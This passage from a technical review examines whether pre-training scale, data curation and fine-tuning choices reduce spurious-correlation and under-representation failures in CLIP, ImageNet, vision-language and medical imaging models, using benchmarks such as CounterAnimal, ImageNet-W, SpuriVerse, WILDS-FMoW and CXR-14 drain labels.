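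DataComp-1B, the filtered counterpart of CommonPool-1B, gives a similar result. Models trained on it have higher ImageNet accuracy, 77.3% against 54.0%. Their worst-group accuracy is 28 points higher on CelebA, but on UrbanCars the average is 62.0% for both datasets. The networks differ again, although this should have favoured the filtered data, since some of the largest models in the study were trained on DataComp-1B. Filtering for well-matched captions clearly improves recognition in general, but the UrbanCars scores give no consistent sign that it also protects against misleading backgrounds and objects.

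### Natural photographs

UrbanCars images are collages, and a combination such as a cow beside a truck in an alley would be unusual for any model. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, instead built a dataset, CounterAnimal, from ordinary wildlife photographs of 45 kinds of animal on the website iNaturalist. They labelled the backgrounds by hand and compared CLIP's zero-shot accuracy between backgrounds for each animal. The background with the highest accuracy became the easy group and the one with the lowest became the hard group, provided the difference was more than five percentage points. CLIP's accuracy on polar bears, for example, was 97.62% on snow (easy) and 70.91% on grass (hard).

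A ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M was used to choose the groups, so selection inflates its 30-point drop from easy to hard. The other models provide a fairer test. The hard group has nearly 6,000 photographs, so the results are also much more precise than those on UrbanCars. The table shows four sizes of network, all trained on LAION-2B. The last column gives the error on the hard group divided by the error on the easy group.

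| Network | Easy group | Hard group | Drop | Hard error / easy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 points | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 points | 1.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 points | 1.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 points | 1.9 |

On this dataset, larger networks do consistently better on the hard group, and the largest network's drop is about half the smallest's. More data of the same kind helps little. Replacing LAION-400M with LAION-2B raised hard-group accuracy by 1.0 point for ViT-B/16 and 3.0 points for ViT-L/14. Replacing LAION-2B with the smaller but filtered DataComp-1B raised it by 11.1 and 13.6 points for the same architectures. Model size and curation therefore help here, but data size hardly does, which is almost the reverse of what Sarridis and colleagues report for UrbanCars.

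*From What to How* (2025) also found that larger versions of CLIP were consistently better at scoring images of a class above distractors that share only a spurious feature with it. It measured this with the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random image of the class scores higher than a random distractor. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change this probability, so a general preference for one label cannot distort it the way it can distort worst-group accuracy. Richer prompts also helped, by amounts that varied with the kind of failure.

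In CounterAnimal, Wang, Lin and colleagues interpret the smaller drop as greater effective robustness in the larger networks. However, the ratio of hard to easy errors rose slightly from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14, because errors fell by 54% on the easy photographs, such as polar bears on snow, and by 51% on the hard ones, such as polar bears on grass.

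## Spurious correlations learned from the pre-training data

Adding images to a pre-training set does not remove a correlation that the new images share with the old ones. Most web photographs of polar bears presumably show snow, and they will show it just as often in a collection ten times as large. A model can therefore learn a spurious correlation during pre-training, before anyone adapts it to a task, sometimes from a cue that nobody would think to check.

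### Watermarks on cardboard boxes

Li and colleagues, who built UrbanCars, found such a cue in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons (cardboard boxes) have a Chinese watermark naming a carton factory or a contact person there, but none of the carton photographs in the validation set do. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has an accuracy of only 48% on the validation cartons, compared with 76% over all categories.

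To measure how much networks rely on the watermark, the researchers created ImageNet-W. They stamped a transparent watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut" written three times, across the middle of every validation photograph. They then calculated two differences:

IN-W gap = accuracy with the watermark − accuracy without it, over all categories

carton gap = accuracy on cartons with the watermark − accuracy on cartons without it

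If adding a watermark raises accuracy on cartons, the network is almost certainly treating the watermark as evidence for the label, because we would otherwise expect covering part of the picture to lower accuracy on every class. The last column of the table shows how much the watermark changes the average probability that the network assigns to "carton" over all 50,000 photographs.

| Network | Training data | IN-W gap | Carton gap | Probability of "carton" |
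|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | −26.7 points | +40 points | +7.56 points |
| ViT-H/14, fully fine-tuned | ImageNet-1k | −3.5 points | +30 points | +0.43 points |
| ViT-H/14, fully fine-tuned | 3.6 billion Instagram images, then ImageNet-1k | −3.1 points | +18 points | +0.35 points |
| ViT-H/14, linear probe | 3.6 billion Instagram images, then ImageNet-1k | −4.9 points | +8 points | +0.19 points |
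| CLIP ViT-H/14, zero-shot | LAION-2B | −3.6 points | +16 points | +0.03 points |

The two fully fine-tuned ViT-H/14 networks lose almost the same accuracy overall, but the one trained on ImageNet-1k alone gains more on cartons. They seem to cope equally well with lettering across a picture but to differ in how much they use it as a cue. The IN-W gap combines these two effects. For the ResNet-50, accuracy fell by 26.7 points while the average probability of "carton" rose by only 7.6, so probably fewer than a third of the new errors were images misclassified as cartons. The other errors presumably occurred because the lettering obscured or distorted the object.

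ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per category, so each carton photograph accounts for two percentage points. The 12-point difference between +30 and +18 therefore amounts to six photographs, and its margin of error is roughly 17 points. Results from two other architectures give the finding some support. Pre-training on a billion Instagram images lowered the carton gap of a large RegNet from 32 to 18 points. Pre-training on OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs lowered the gap of a ViT-B/32 from 34 points to either 24 or 16, depending on how the researchers averaged several fine-tuned versions.

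The carton gap can also shrink without more data. Training a ResNet-50 with CutMix on the same ImageNet-1k images cut its gap from 40 to 22 points, although CutMix severely hurt performance on Waterbirds. Better recognition of cartons could also shrink the gap, even if the network relied on the watermark as much as before, because a network that already recognises 80% of cartons without a watermark can gain at most 20 points when one is added.

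CLIP's gain of 16 points cannot come from ImageNet's labels, because the zero-shot model never trained on them. Li and colleagues also found watermarked carton photographs in LAION, and suggest that CLIP learned the correlation there. This is plausible, but they did not test it by removing those photographs and retraining. CLIP's average probability of "carton" rose by 12 points on cartons but by almost nothing over all images. The watermark apparently helps CLIP classify a box as a carton, but rarely causes it to classify unrelated objects as cartons.

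### Why image-text training can favour the background

Setlur and colleagues use a simplified model to explain how contrastive training, which matches images with their captions, can produce such a bias. In terms of Waterbirds, each image has a label *y* (1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird) and a background *c* (1 for water, −1 for land). The two agree with probability *p*. The image encoder receives three inputs:

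- The *core feature* equals *y* plus random noise with variance σ².
- The *background feature* equals *c* exactly.
- The remaining inputs are noise unrelated to either.

There are only four captions, one for each kind of bird and one for each background. The caption "waterbird" comes with a random image of a waterbird, and the caption "water" with a random image of a water background. If φ is the image encoder and ω the text encoder, training minimises

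−2 E[φ(*x*)·ω(*t*)] over matching pairs + E[(φ(*x*)·ω(*t*))²] over random pairs

The first term rewards high similarity between an image and its own caption, and the second penalises strong similarity between images and captions paired at random.

When *p* is high, "waterbird" and "water" are paired with almost the same images, so training does little to separate them in the text encoder. In the theorem, their text features are identical. The image encoder gives more weight to the background when the core feature is noisy, because the backgrounds of images with the same caption are then more alike than the birds. The resulting zero-shot classifier identifies birds in its worst group less accurately than chance but recognises backgrounds nearly perfectly.

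The weights are easy to calculate for linear encoders if we drop the theorem's additional constraints. With *r* = 2*p* − 1 for the correlation between bird and background, the loss is smallest when the caption "waterbird" gives the two features these weights:

core weight = (1 − *r*²) / (1 + σ² − *r*²)

background weight = *r*σ² / (1 + σ² − *r*²)

The caption "landbird" gets the same weights with the opposite sign. The table shows the consequences in three cases, assuming normally distributed noise, as the theorem does.

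| Bird and background agree | Noise variance σ² | Core weight | Background weight | Accuracy when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 0.16 | 0.76 | About 0% |
| 75% | 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 63% |
| 95% | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 95% |

The number of images does not appear in either formula, so training on more images of the same kind estimates these weights more precisely but does not change their true values. Setlur and colleagues accordingly prove their result for unlimited pre-training data. Accuracy improves if bird and background agree less often in the data, or if the core feature becomes clearer.

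The last row of the table shows why the theorem doesn't prove that scale can never help. A linear encoder takes the core feature as given, whereas a deep network computes its own features from pixels, and a larger one may represent the bird with less noise. That would fit the results on CounterAnimal, the wildlife photo collection on which larger CLIP models did better but more LAION data helped little.

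Other assumptions also favour the background. It carries no noise, and no caption mentions both the bird and its surroundings, as a real caption might ("a duck on a lawn"). The prediction is more extreme than the same researchers' measurements, in which CLIP ViT-L/14 classified 59% of its worst Waterbirds group correctly with their prompts. The theorem is best read as describing a mechanism that can operate in CLIP, not as estimating its strength.

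Wang, Lin and colleagues, who created CounterAnimal, prove a similar result for a different contrastive loss. They too assume that the background is a stronger and less noisy signal than the animal.

They also tested whether contrastive training protects a model when the data are biased. They fine-tuned CLIP on photographs of nine classes of object. In each class, 80% of the images had a background colour specific to that class. The test images had background colours from other classes. The table shows results for ViT-B/16.

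| Training on the coloured images | Colours as in training | Colours changed |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| Contrastive, caption names the object | 97.9% | 21.0% |
| Contrastive, caption names object and colour | 97.1% | 1.7% |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 94.8% | 1.3% |

Contrastive fine-tuning left the model almost as dependent on colour as supervised fine-tuning did. Naming the colour in the caption did not help the model separate object from background, which makes it less likely that richer captions would solve the problem. The original CLIP model was barely affected by the colours, so the bias came from the fine-tuning data, and pre-training on 400 million image-text pairs did not prevent it.

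### The dispute over CounterAnimal

On CounterAnimal, Wang and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers trained only on the labelled photographs of ImageNet-1k often lost less accuracy than CLIP did when the backgrounds changed from easy to hard.

| Network | Training data | Easy group | Hard group | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 points |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1k | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 points |
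| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B (2 billion filtered pairs) | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 points |

The ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-1k and the one trained on DFN-2B are equally accurate on the easy photographs. On the hard ones, the ImageNet network is 4.4 points more accurate, although it was trained on less than a thousandth as many images. An earlier version of the study, titled *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, centred on this comparison.

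The comparison is doubtful because the hard backgrounds were chosen using a CLIP model's failures. Such a test will tend to make CLIP models look worse than other networks. The ranking might have been different if the backgrounds had been chosen using an ImageNet classifier.

Wang and colleagues reply that they wanted to expose the correlations CLIP learns, so they had to use a CLIP model to choose the photographs. They point out that CLIP models with other architectures and training data also lose accuracy on the hard group. When comparing model and data sizes, they leave out the architecture and the dataset of the model they used to choose the photographs.

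Their reply convincingly shows that the chosen backgrounds are hard for CLIP models in general, but it doesn't justify ranking ImageNet networks above CLIP. ImageNet networks had labelled training examples of all 45 kinds of animal, whereas CLIP had to recognise them from their names. A ResNet-50 also loses 15 points, so whatever makes these photographs difficult affects it too.

*From What to How* reports the opposite ranking on a different test, with CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers. Its test included cues found by examining CLIP's own features, along with 50 artefacts known from one dataset. CLIP did much worse than the linear classifiers on ambiguous class names, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and on images containing misleading text. The ranking evidently depends a good deal on which type of model's weaknesses the test was designed to find.

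Another objection is that the background may not cause the drop in accuracy. Unlike the pasted birds in Waterbirds, animals in natural photographs can differ in more than their surroundings. CLIP's accuracy on flamingos falls from 79.7% in water to 55.5% against the sky, but a flamingo against the sky is usually flying, so its shape and size in the picture differ from those of a flamingo standing in water. Some of the drop may be due to this difference in pose.

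*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested this by isolating the animal from its surroundings before classification. For two strong CLIP models, the gaps between the groups stayed at about 10 and 6 points with or without this step, so background alone can't explain them. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the errors mainly to changes in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar animals. It introduces another benchmark, COVAR, which varies these factors for each category, and tests 18 versions of CLIP on it.

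The objection is serious for anyone who uses CounterAnimal to measure reliance on backgrounds, as researchers still do. For example, *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a model's internal representation of an image, trains on the common backgrounds and tests on the uncommon ones.

### Biases that survive fine-tuning

*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) tests whether fine-tuning on clean data removes a bias learned in pre-training. It starts from the same algebra as the theorem of Cohen-Wang and colleagues but draws the less encouraging conclusion that a harmful cue can survive fine-tuning if the new data never include it.

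For their first experiment, Salman and colleagues added a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, trained a ResNet-18 on the result and adapted it to other datasets that did not contain the square. They then measured

Pr[the network mislabels the image with the square, given that it labels the original correctly]

On all the target datasets, this probability was higher than for a network with clean pre-training. The effect was strongest with frozen features and a newly trained last layer, and weaker with full fine-tuning. Putting the square on more of the dog images made the original network more sensitive to it, but had no consistent effect after transfer.

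When the square was added to target images at random, so that it no longer predicted any class, full fine-tuning removed the bias, but training only a new last layer did not. Last-layer retraining works well on Waterbirds, but it can do little to remove the bias if pre-training has mixed the cue into the features that the new task needs.

The full fine-tuning result may be partly specific to ResNet-18. The other architectures tested on CIFAR-10 were more resistant to the square than ResNet-18 after full fine-tuning, but not with frozen features.

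Because a yellow square is artificial, the researchers also tested the idea on faces from CelebA. They pre-trained a network to tell old faces from young ones on 10,000 photographs, in which 80% of the men were old and 80% of the women were young. They then adapted it to 10,000 other faces, with each gender included split equally between old and young. One version of this dataset contained only women, one was 80% women and one was half women. In every version, the network remained more sensitive to gender than a network pre-trained on balanced faces, even after full fine-tuning.

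The result for the half-women version is hard to reconcile with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' theorem. All four combinations of age and gender were equally common in the new data, so the theorem implies that the starting weights should have made no difference by the end of training. But the theorem leaves out the effect of pre-training on a network's features. Using gender to help estimate age reduced how much the network needed to learn about wrinkles during pre-training, and training on 10,000 balanced faces apparently did not fill that gap.

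The last set of experiments used biases already present in ImageNet. ImageNet networks tend to predict "chainlink fence" when an image contains a chain-like pattern and "tennis ball" when it contains a yellow circle. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned such networks on CIFAR-10, which has neither category, and then laid the pattern or the circle over the test images. This shifted the fine-tuned networks' predictions heavily towards particular classes, but did not have this effect on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

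Pre-training therefore made these networks less robust to a change that was absent from the task's data. This does not contradict Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who say only that pre-training can help with such out-of-support shifts. But it shows that what a network carries over from pre-training can be harmful as well as useful. The damage in practice depends on how often the cue appears, and few photographs of aircraft or flowers will have a chain-link pattern across them.

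Research on language models has attributed more of the bias to the fine-tuning data. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022) reduced social biases in models before fine-tuning them on two classification tasks, but this did little to reduce discrimination afterwards. Biases in the fine-tuning data better explained the remaining differences. However, simple changes to how often words occurred together in that data were ineffective for pre-trained models, so pre-training still played some part.

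### Models that answer questions about images

Newer vision-language models combine an image encoder with a language model and answer questions in words. Nobody can list every correlation in their web-scale training data, so *Escaping the SpuriVerse* starts from the errors of one strong model and traces them to their causes.

GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong. It attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious correlation, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. In one example, a person holds an umbrella under a sunny sky and the model answers that it is raining. For each of the 194 questions, the researchers generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the question if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. The final benchmark has 124 real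 images and 1,240 synthetic ones, all with the misleading feature.

| Model | Real images | Synthetic images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
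| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All fifteen models in the study scored below random guessing on the real images, but the way the questions were selected exaggerates this result. GPT-4o had already answered every one of them wrongly, so its 15.3% score mainly reflects how often its answers change between runs. Other models share many of its mistakes, so the selection lowers their scores too. The synthetic images are a somewhat fairer test, although the team also used GPT-4o and two other models to decide which images to keep.

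This problem affects comparisons between model sizes less. The larger Llama model was five points better than the smaller one on ordinary questions but about five points worse on the misleading ones, while the larger Qwen model did about as well as the smaller one. With only 124 real images, each score has a margin of error of about eight points, so these results show no clear benefit or harm from size. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

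Prompting helped these models more than it helped CLIP on Waterbirds, probably because they can follow instructions. Prompting GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features and answer without relying on them raised its accuracy from 16.1% to 41.9% on the real images and from 42.9% to 58.1% on the synthetic ones. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only two points.

Fine-tuning had a larger effect. The researchers trained the smaller Qwen model on synthetic images for some of the correlations and tested it on others. Accuracy on the unseen real images rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. Adding ordinary questions to the training data resulted in 64.8% accuracy on the unseen real images and 74.5% on ordinary questions.

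They suggest that the model had learned to pay attention to the whole scene, and that it did worse on ordinary questions because it had previously relied on shortcuts to answer them. But the model may instead have learned to avoid tempting answers, including correct ones, because the most tempting answer was wrong in every synthetic training example. Testing it on images where the usual cue points to the right answer, such as umbrellas in rain, would help distinguish the two explanations.

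## Regions, patients and demographic groups

Unlike the images in Waterbirds, CelebA and UrbanCars, satellite images and chest X-rays do not resemble the web photographs in large pre-training sets, so they test whether the benefits of pre-training extend to less familiar material. Worst-group failures on these images also matter more in practice, because the worst groups include regions with few labelled images and patients with untreated collapsed lungs.

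### Satellite images from five regions

WILDS-FMoW is a version of the FMoW satellite image dataset prepared for the WILDS benchmark. A classifier assigns each image to one of 62 types of building or land use. The groups are five world regions, and the main score is accuracy in the region where the classifier is least accurate. The training images date from 2002 to 2012 and the test images from 2016 and 2017, so the benchmark also tests accuracy under changes over time.

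Izmailov and colleagues list the number of training images for each region. The last column divides it by the 62 classes.

| Region | Training images | Share | Average per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 34,816 | 45% | 562 |
| Americas | 20,973 | 27% | 338 |
| Asia | 17,809 | 23% | 287 |
| Oceania | 1,641 | 2% | 26 |
| Africa | 1,582 | 2% | 26 |

A ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet-1k and fine-tuned with standard training reached 31.4% accuracy on its worst region. Refitting the final layer on held-out images, with equal numbers from each region, raised this to 41.6%. The best result, 50.6%, came from ConvNeXt Small, a newer and larger network, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and with its final layer refitted in the same way. The best entry on the public leaderboard at the time had 47.6%, but the refitting trains on validation images, which most methods don't do. Even the best network still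 mislabels about half the images from its worst region, although guessing among the 62 classes would score below 2%.

A stronger pre-trained network reduced worst-group error by a much smaller proportion here than on Waterbirds. The table compares the worst-group error of a ResNet-50 with that of the best network on each dataset, both with a balanced final layer.

| Dataset | ResNet-50 | Best network | Reduction in errors |
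|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 8.9% | 2.8% | 69% |
| CelebA | 10.6% | 7.8% | 26% |
| WILDS-FMoW | 58.4% | 49.4% | 15% |

Izmailov and colleagues tried only the smaller ConvNeXt networks on the WILDS-FMoW satellite images to save compute, so 15% may understate what pre-training can do. But the order of the three datasets fits the suspicion that Waterbirds exaggerates the benefit of ImageNet-21k. Training the features on the task itself improved every network on WILDS-FMoW but made little difference for most networks on Waterbirds. Pre-training still mattered for the satellite images, since a ResNet-50 trained from random weights was not competitive.

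As on Waterbirds, a single fine-tuning choice could matter more than the choice of pre-trained network. After refitting, the ResNet-50 reached a worst-region accuracy of 30% with mixup, compared with 42% without augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that blending such detailed images makes training too difficult.

### Too few images or a misleading cue

A region can have low accuracy simply because the training set contains few images of it. This under-representation differs from a spurious correlation. On Waterbirds, the background is misleading for some groups, so the classifier has to rely on it less. On WILDS-FMoW, the classifier does not need to ignore the region, as Izmailov and colleagues point out. A school in Africa may look different from one in Europe, and a network can learn to recognise both without getting worse at either.

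The CelebA training set contains more than 68,000 men, so men are well represented, but few of them are blond. Adding more photographs of men with the same mix of hair colours would leave gender just as useful for guessing the hair-colour label.

Group DRO affects the two problems differently. The first row of the table shows how many points it added to worst-group accuracy over standard training when the researchers stopped training at the best point. The second row shows the gain from refitting the final layer after standard training.

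| Gain in worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | WILDS-FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 22 points | 47 points | 2 points |
| Balanced final layer | 22 points | 45 points | 10 points |

Group DRO can change how much a network relies on a cue, but it doesn't add images. There are about 26 African images per class, so giving them more weight evidently helps little.

Refitting the final layer on balanced data helped more on WILDS-FMoW, but balance may not be the main reason. The held-out images come from later years, like the test images, so refitting also adapts the layer to later data. It added nine points even to a network already trained with Group DRO. It did not do this on Waterbirds or CelebA, and Izmailov and colleagues attribute the difference to the later dates. Fitting the layer to later images in their original regional proportions would show how much balancing contributes.

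Region may also mislead the classifier, since some land uses are more common on one continent than another. Accuracy by region alone can't show this, because each region's score mixes images that fit the local pattern with images that don't.

### Combining CLIP with last-layer retraining

Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose WILDS-FMoW because it has two difficulties. The later years contain unfamiliar images, while the regional imbalance affects kinds of image that the training data already contain. According to their rule of thumb, pre-training should help with the later years, and last-layer retraining should help with the imbalance. If so, the two remedies should correct different images, and using both should correct most of the images that either one corrects. Testing this prediction requires a dataset with both difficulties.

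They trained 100 ResNet-50 networks from scratch, on random subsets of 25% to 100% of the training data, to establish how worst-region accuracy varies with ordinary accuracy. They then trained a linear probe on a ResNet-50 pre-trained with CLIP and fine-tuned the whole network from there. For last-layer retraining, they weighted the held-out images so that every region counted equally. They counted an image as corrected if, across 64 trials, the baseline often got it wrong and the network with the remedy often got it right.

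Pre-training and last-layer retraining each gave some effective robustness, and together they gave the most. The two methods corrected mostly different images, and combining them corrected most of both sets.

This is good evidence that anyone working with such data should use both. It is weaker evidence for the proposed explanation, because the held-out images were also taken later than the training images. Last-layer retraining may have helped with the change over time as well as with the regions. Counting the corrected images by region would help settle this, since corrections from balancing should be concentrated in the regions with few training images.

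The benefit may also depend on the kind of pre-training, since Miller and colleagues found no such gain from ImageNet pre-training on these satellite images. CLIP's larger and more varied data could explain why Cohen-Wang and colleagues found an effect, but the different fine-tuning method or CLIP's modified ResNet-50 could also explain it.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. In CXR-14, a public collection of chest X-rays, many images labelled as pneumothorax show a drain already in place. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks trained on this collection use the drain as a shortcut and do much worse on patients without one. These patients most need the diagnosis, because doctors normally insert a drain only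 after diagnosing a pneumothorax.

About 95% of the X-rays show no pneumothorax, so a classifier could reach about 95% accuracy by never predicting the disease. Izmailov and colleagues therefore use the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random X-ray with pneumothorax a higher score than a random one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. They calculate the AUC separately for pneumothorax patients with and without a drain, and the lower of the two is the *worst-group AUC*.

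The validation set has 300 pneumothorax images with a drain and 204 without. If no patient without pneumothorax had a drain, a classifier that detected drains perfectly and used nothing else would have an AUC of 100% for the pneumothorax images with a drain and 50% for those without. Its overall AUC would be about 80%, even though it used no information about the lungs.

A DenseNet-121, a convolutional network pre-trained on ImageNet-1k, had a worst-group AUC of 68.8% after standard training. Refitting its final layer raised this to 71.6%. Balancing the classes during training had almost the same effect (71.3%) and required no labels for the drains. Combining the two gave 72.5%, a small improvement compared with those on Waterbirds and CelebA.

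Refitting probably helped so little because the researchers could not build a balanced set of images, in which the drain did not predict the disease. They had drain labels only for patients with pneumothorax, so they fitted the new layer to all the validation images instead. They also argue that the classifier should not ignore the drain, since using it doesn't necessarily harm the other groups. The classifier mainly needs to get better at recognising pneumothorax when no drain is visible.

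Better pre-trained features could help with that, but the evidence is limited. Across 40 networks with different architectures and pre-training, worst-group AUC rose roughly in line with overall AUC. Some of this relation arises because both measures include the pneumothorax patients without a drain, who make up about 40% of the pneumothorax cases in the validation set. Unlike on the other three image datasets, refitting the final layer often failed to improve these networks.

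### Drain labels from GPT-4V

Patients without pneumothorax can also have a drain, because doctors use the same kind of tube to remove fluid from around the lung. Setlur and colleagues therefore needed drain labels for all patients. They used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that answers questions about images, to label 2,400 X-rays from CXR-14. In the prompt, they explained where a drain enters the chest and which way it points, and asked the model to give its reasoning before answering yes or no. The resulting dataset, CXR-Drain, has all four combinations of disease and drain.

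They then trained linear classifiers on features from MedCLIP, a CLIP-style model pre-trained on medical images and text. JTT (Just Train Twice) gives extra weight to the examples that a first classifier got wrong. Their own method, Prompting for Robustness, used GPT-4V's labels to define the groups.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 51.8% | 76.1% |
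| JTT | 56.5% | 77.5% |
| Prompting for Robustness | 68.6% | 76.7% |

Medical pre-training did not prevent the failure, since the standard probe did little better than random guessing on its worst group. The experiment doesn't show whether MedCLIP's features were better or worse than a general model's, because it included no other pre-training for this task. These figures are accuracies, so they aren't comparable with the AUC values above.

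On CXR-Drain, the worst group is not the smallest one. Many remedies for spurious correlations give extra weight to small groups, on the assumption that these have the most errors, so here they could give extra weight to the wrong patients. Group DRO avoids this by choosing groups by their loss, which may be why Prompting for Robustness gained almost 17 points on the worst group without lowering average accuracy.

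Setlur and colleagues used GPT-4V's labels both to train the classifier and to define the test groups, though they expect those labels to contain errors. If GPT-4V consistently misses faint tubes, for example, the test would count patients with faint tubes as having no drain. The reported gain therefore applies to the groups as GPT-4V labels them. Having radiologists label even a few hundred of the test images would show how closely these groups match the real ones.

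### Age, sex and race in medical models

Models can also perform unevenly across patient groups that have no visible marker, such as a drain, for a doctor to check. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used five datasets from around the world to compare board-certified radiologists with models that detect disease in chest X-rays without labelled training examples. The models consistently underdiagnosed marginalised groups relative to the radiologists, and underdiagnosis rates were even higher for patients in two of these groups, such as Black women.

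The models were not trained on labelled data for the task, so the disparity presumably comes from pre-training, the wording of the prompts or the threshold for reporting a disease. A model may rank patients equally well within each group but give systematically lower scores to one group, and a single threshold would then miss more disease in that group. Lowering the threshold could reduce missed diagnoses without further pre-training, but it would also produce more false alarms.

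Yang and colleagues also found that the models' features contain a good deal of demographic information. This shows that a model could use race or sex as a cue, but not that it does. On Waterbirds, for example, a classifier can do well on the worst group even though its features still contain information about the background.

### A billion photographs from 192 countries

Pre-training on more varied images is a natural remedy for under-representation. Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022) tested it at very large scale in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images Without Supervision*. They cite earlier findings that males aged 15 to 29 are the largest demographic group in ImageNet, and that models trained on ImageNet work poorly on photographs from non-Western countries.

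Researchers trained a network on a billion public Instagram images, chosen at random without filtering for quality or content. A sample of ten million of these images included photos from 192 countries. The collection is still not a random sample of the world, because it reflects what people choose to post publicly, and the researchers left out images from the European Union to comply with its privacy law.

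The network learned without labels, using a method called SwAV. SwAV makes two altered copies of each image, assigns each copy to learned clusters, and trains the network to predict one copy's assignment from the other. Training therefore doesn't depend on a list of categories chosen in advance, which may leave out things that are common in some countries.

The number of images of a group depends on both its share of the data and the size of the collection:

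images of the group = share × total images

A country that supplies 0.1% of the images has a million in a collection of a billion, but only about 1,300 in a collection the size of ImageNet-1k. A larger collection can therefore help an under-represented group even if the group's share stays the same. It does not help in the same way with a spurious correlation, because the share of images in which the cue is misleading also stays the same.

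The network also needs enough capacity to learn from rare images. Goyal and colleagues report that in earlier work, a model with one billion parameters stopped improving after 32 million images. They argue that a smaller network may learn only the most common concepts, so they built one with ten billion parameters.

They evaluated it on more than 50 benchmarks, including tests of fairness and geographic diversity, and concluded that it is fairer, less harmful and less biased than supervised models or models trained on ImageNet. Some of its useful properties were much weaker in smaller networks trained on the same images, which supports their argument about capacity. The comparison with ImageNet models is harder to interpret because the new network differs in size, training method, and the number and geographic variety of its training images. Training the same network on a billion images from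 only a few countries would show how much geographic variety contributes.

### Household objects around the world

*Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) reports less encouraging results from tests of nearly 100 vision models on two collections of photographs of household objects from around the world. Every model was less accurate in some regions than in others, by 7 to 20 percentage points even for CLIP models. The gap was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest.

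The accuracy gap between regions can widen even when a model improves in the worst region. Suppose an old model scores 20% in the best region and 15% in the worst, and a new one scores 70% and 55%. Accuracy rises by 50 points in the best region and 40 in the worst, so both regions benefit even though the gap triples from 5 to 15 points.

Richards and colleagues also found in early experiments that retraining only the last layer on more representative data reduced the geographic disparity by over two thirds on both collections. The features must therefore already have contained much of the information needed for the disadvantaged regions. This resembles the result on Waterbirds, although here the new data may have helped by showing what a stove or a toothbrush looks like in more countries rather than by breaking a link between background and label.

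*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether scale itself helps. It covers models trained on up to 100 billion image-text pairs, about eight times as many as the largest dataset in the OpenCLIP comparison. Performance levelled off on many common benchmarks, which mostly reflect Western content. It improved more on tasks that measure cultural diversity and on languages with little text on the web.

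The formula above may explain why. If a regional dish appears in one of every billion pairs, a collection of 10 billion contains about ten examples and a collection of 100 billion about a hundred. A model trained on the smaller collection has already seen millions of ordinary dogs and cars, so ten times more data teaches it little more about them. Scores on a benchmark of common objects could therefore stop improving with more data while performance on rarer groups was still rising.

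Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also found that filtering the data with a CLIP-style model, a common way to improve quality, can reduce cultural diversity. The filter keeps image-text pairs that an existing model scores as well matched, and that model will tend to recognise fewer matches for objects that were rare in its training data. In the CounterAnimal tests, filtering improved CLIP's accuracy on animals in unusual surroundings, so it may reduce errors caused by misleading backgrounds but make under-representation worse.
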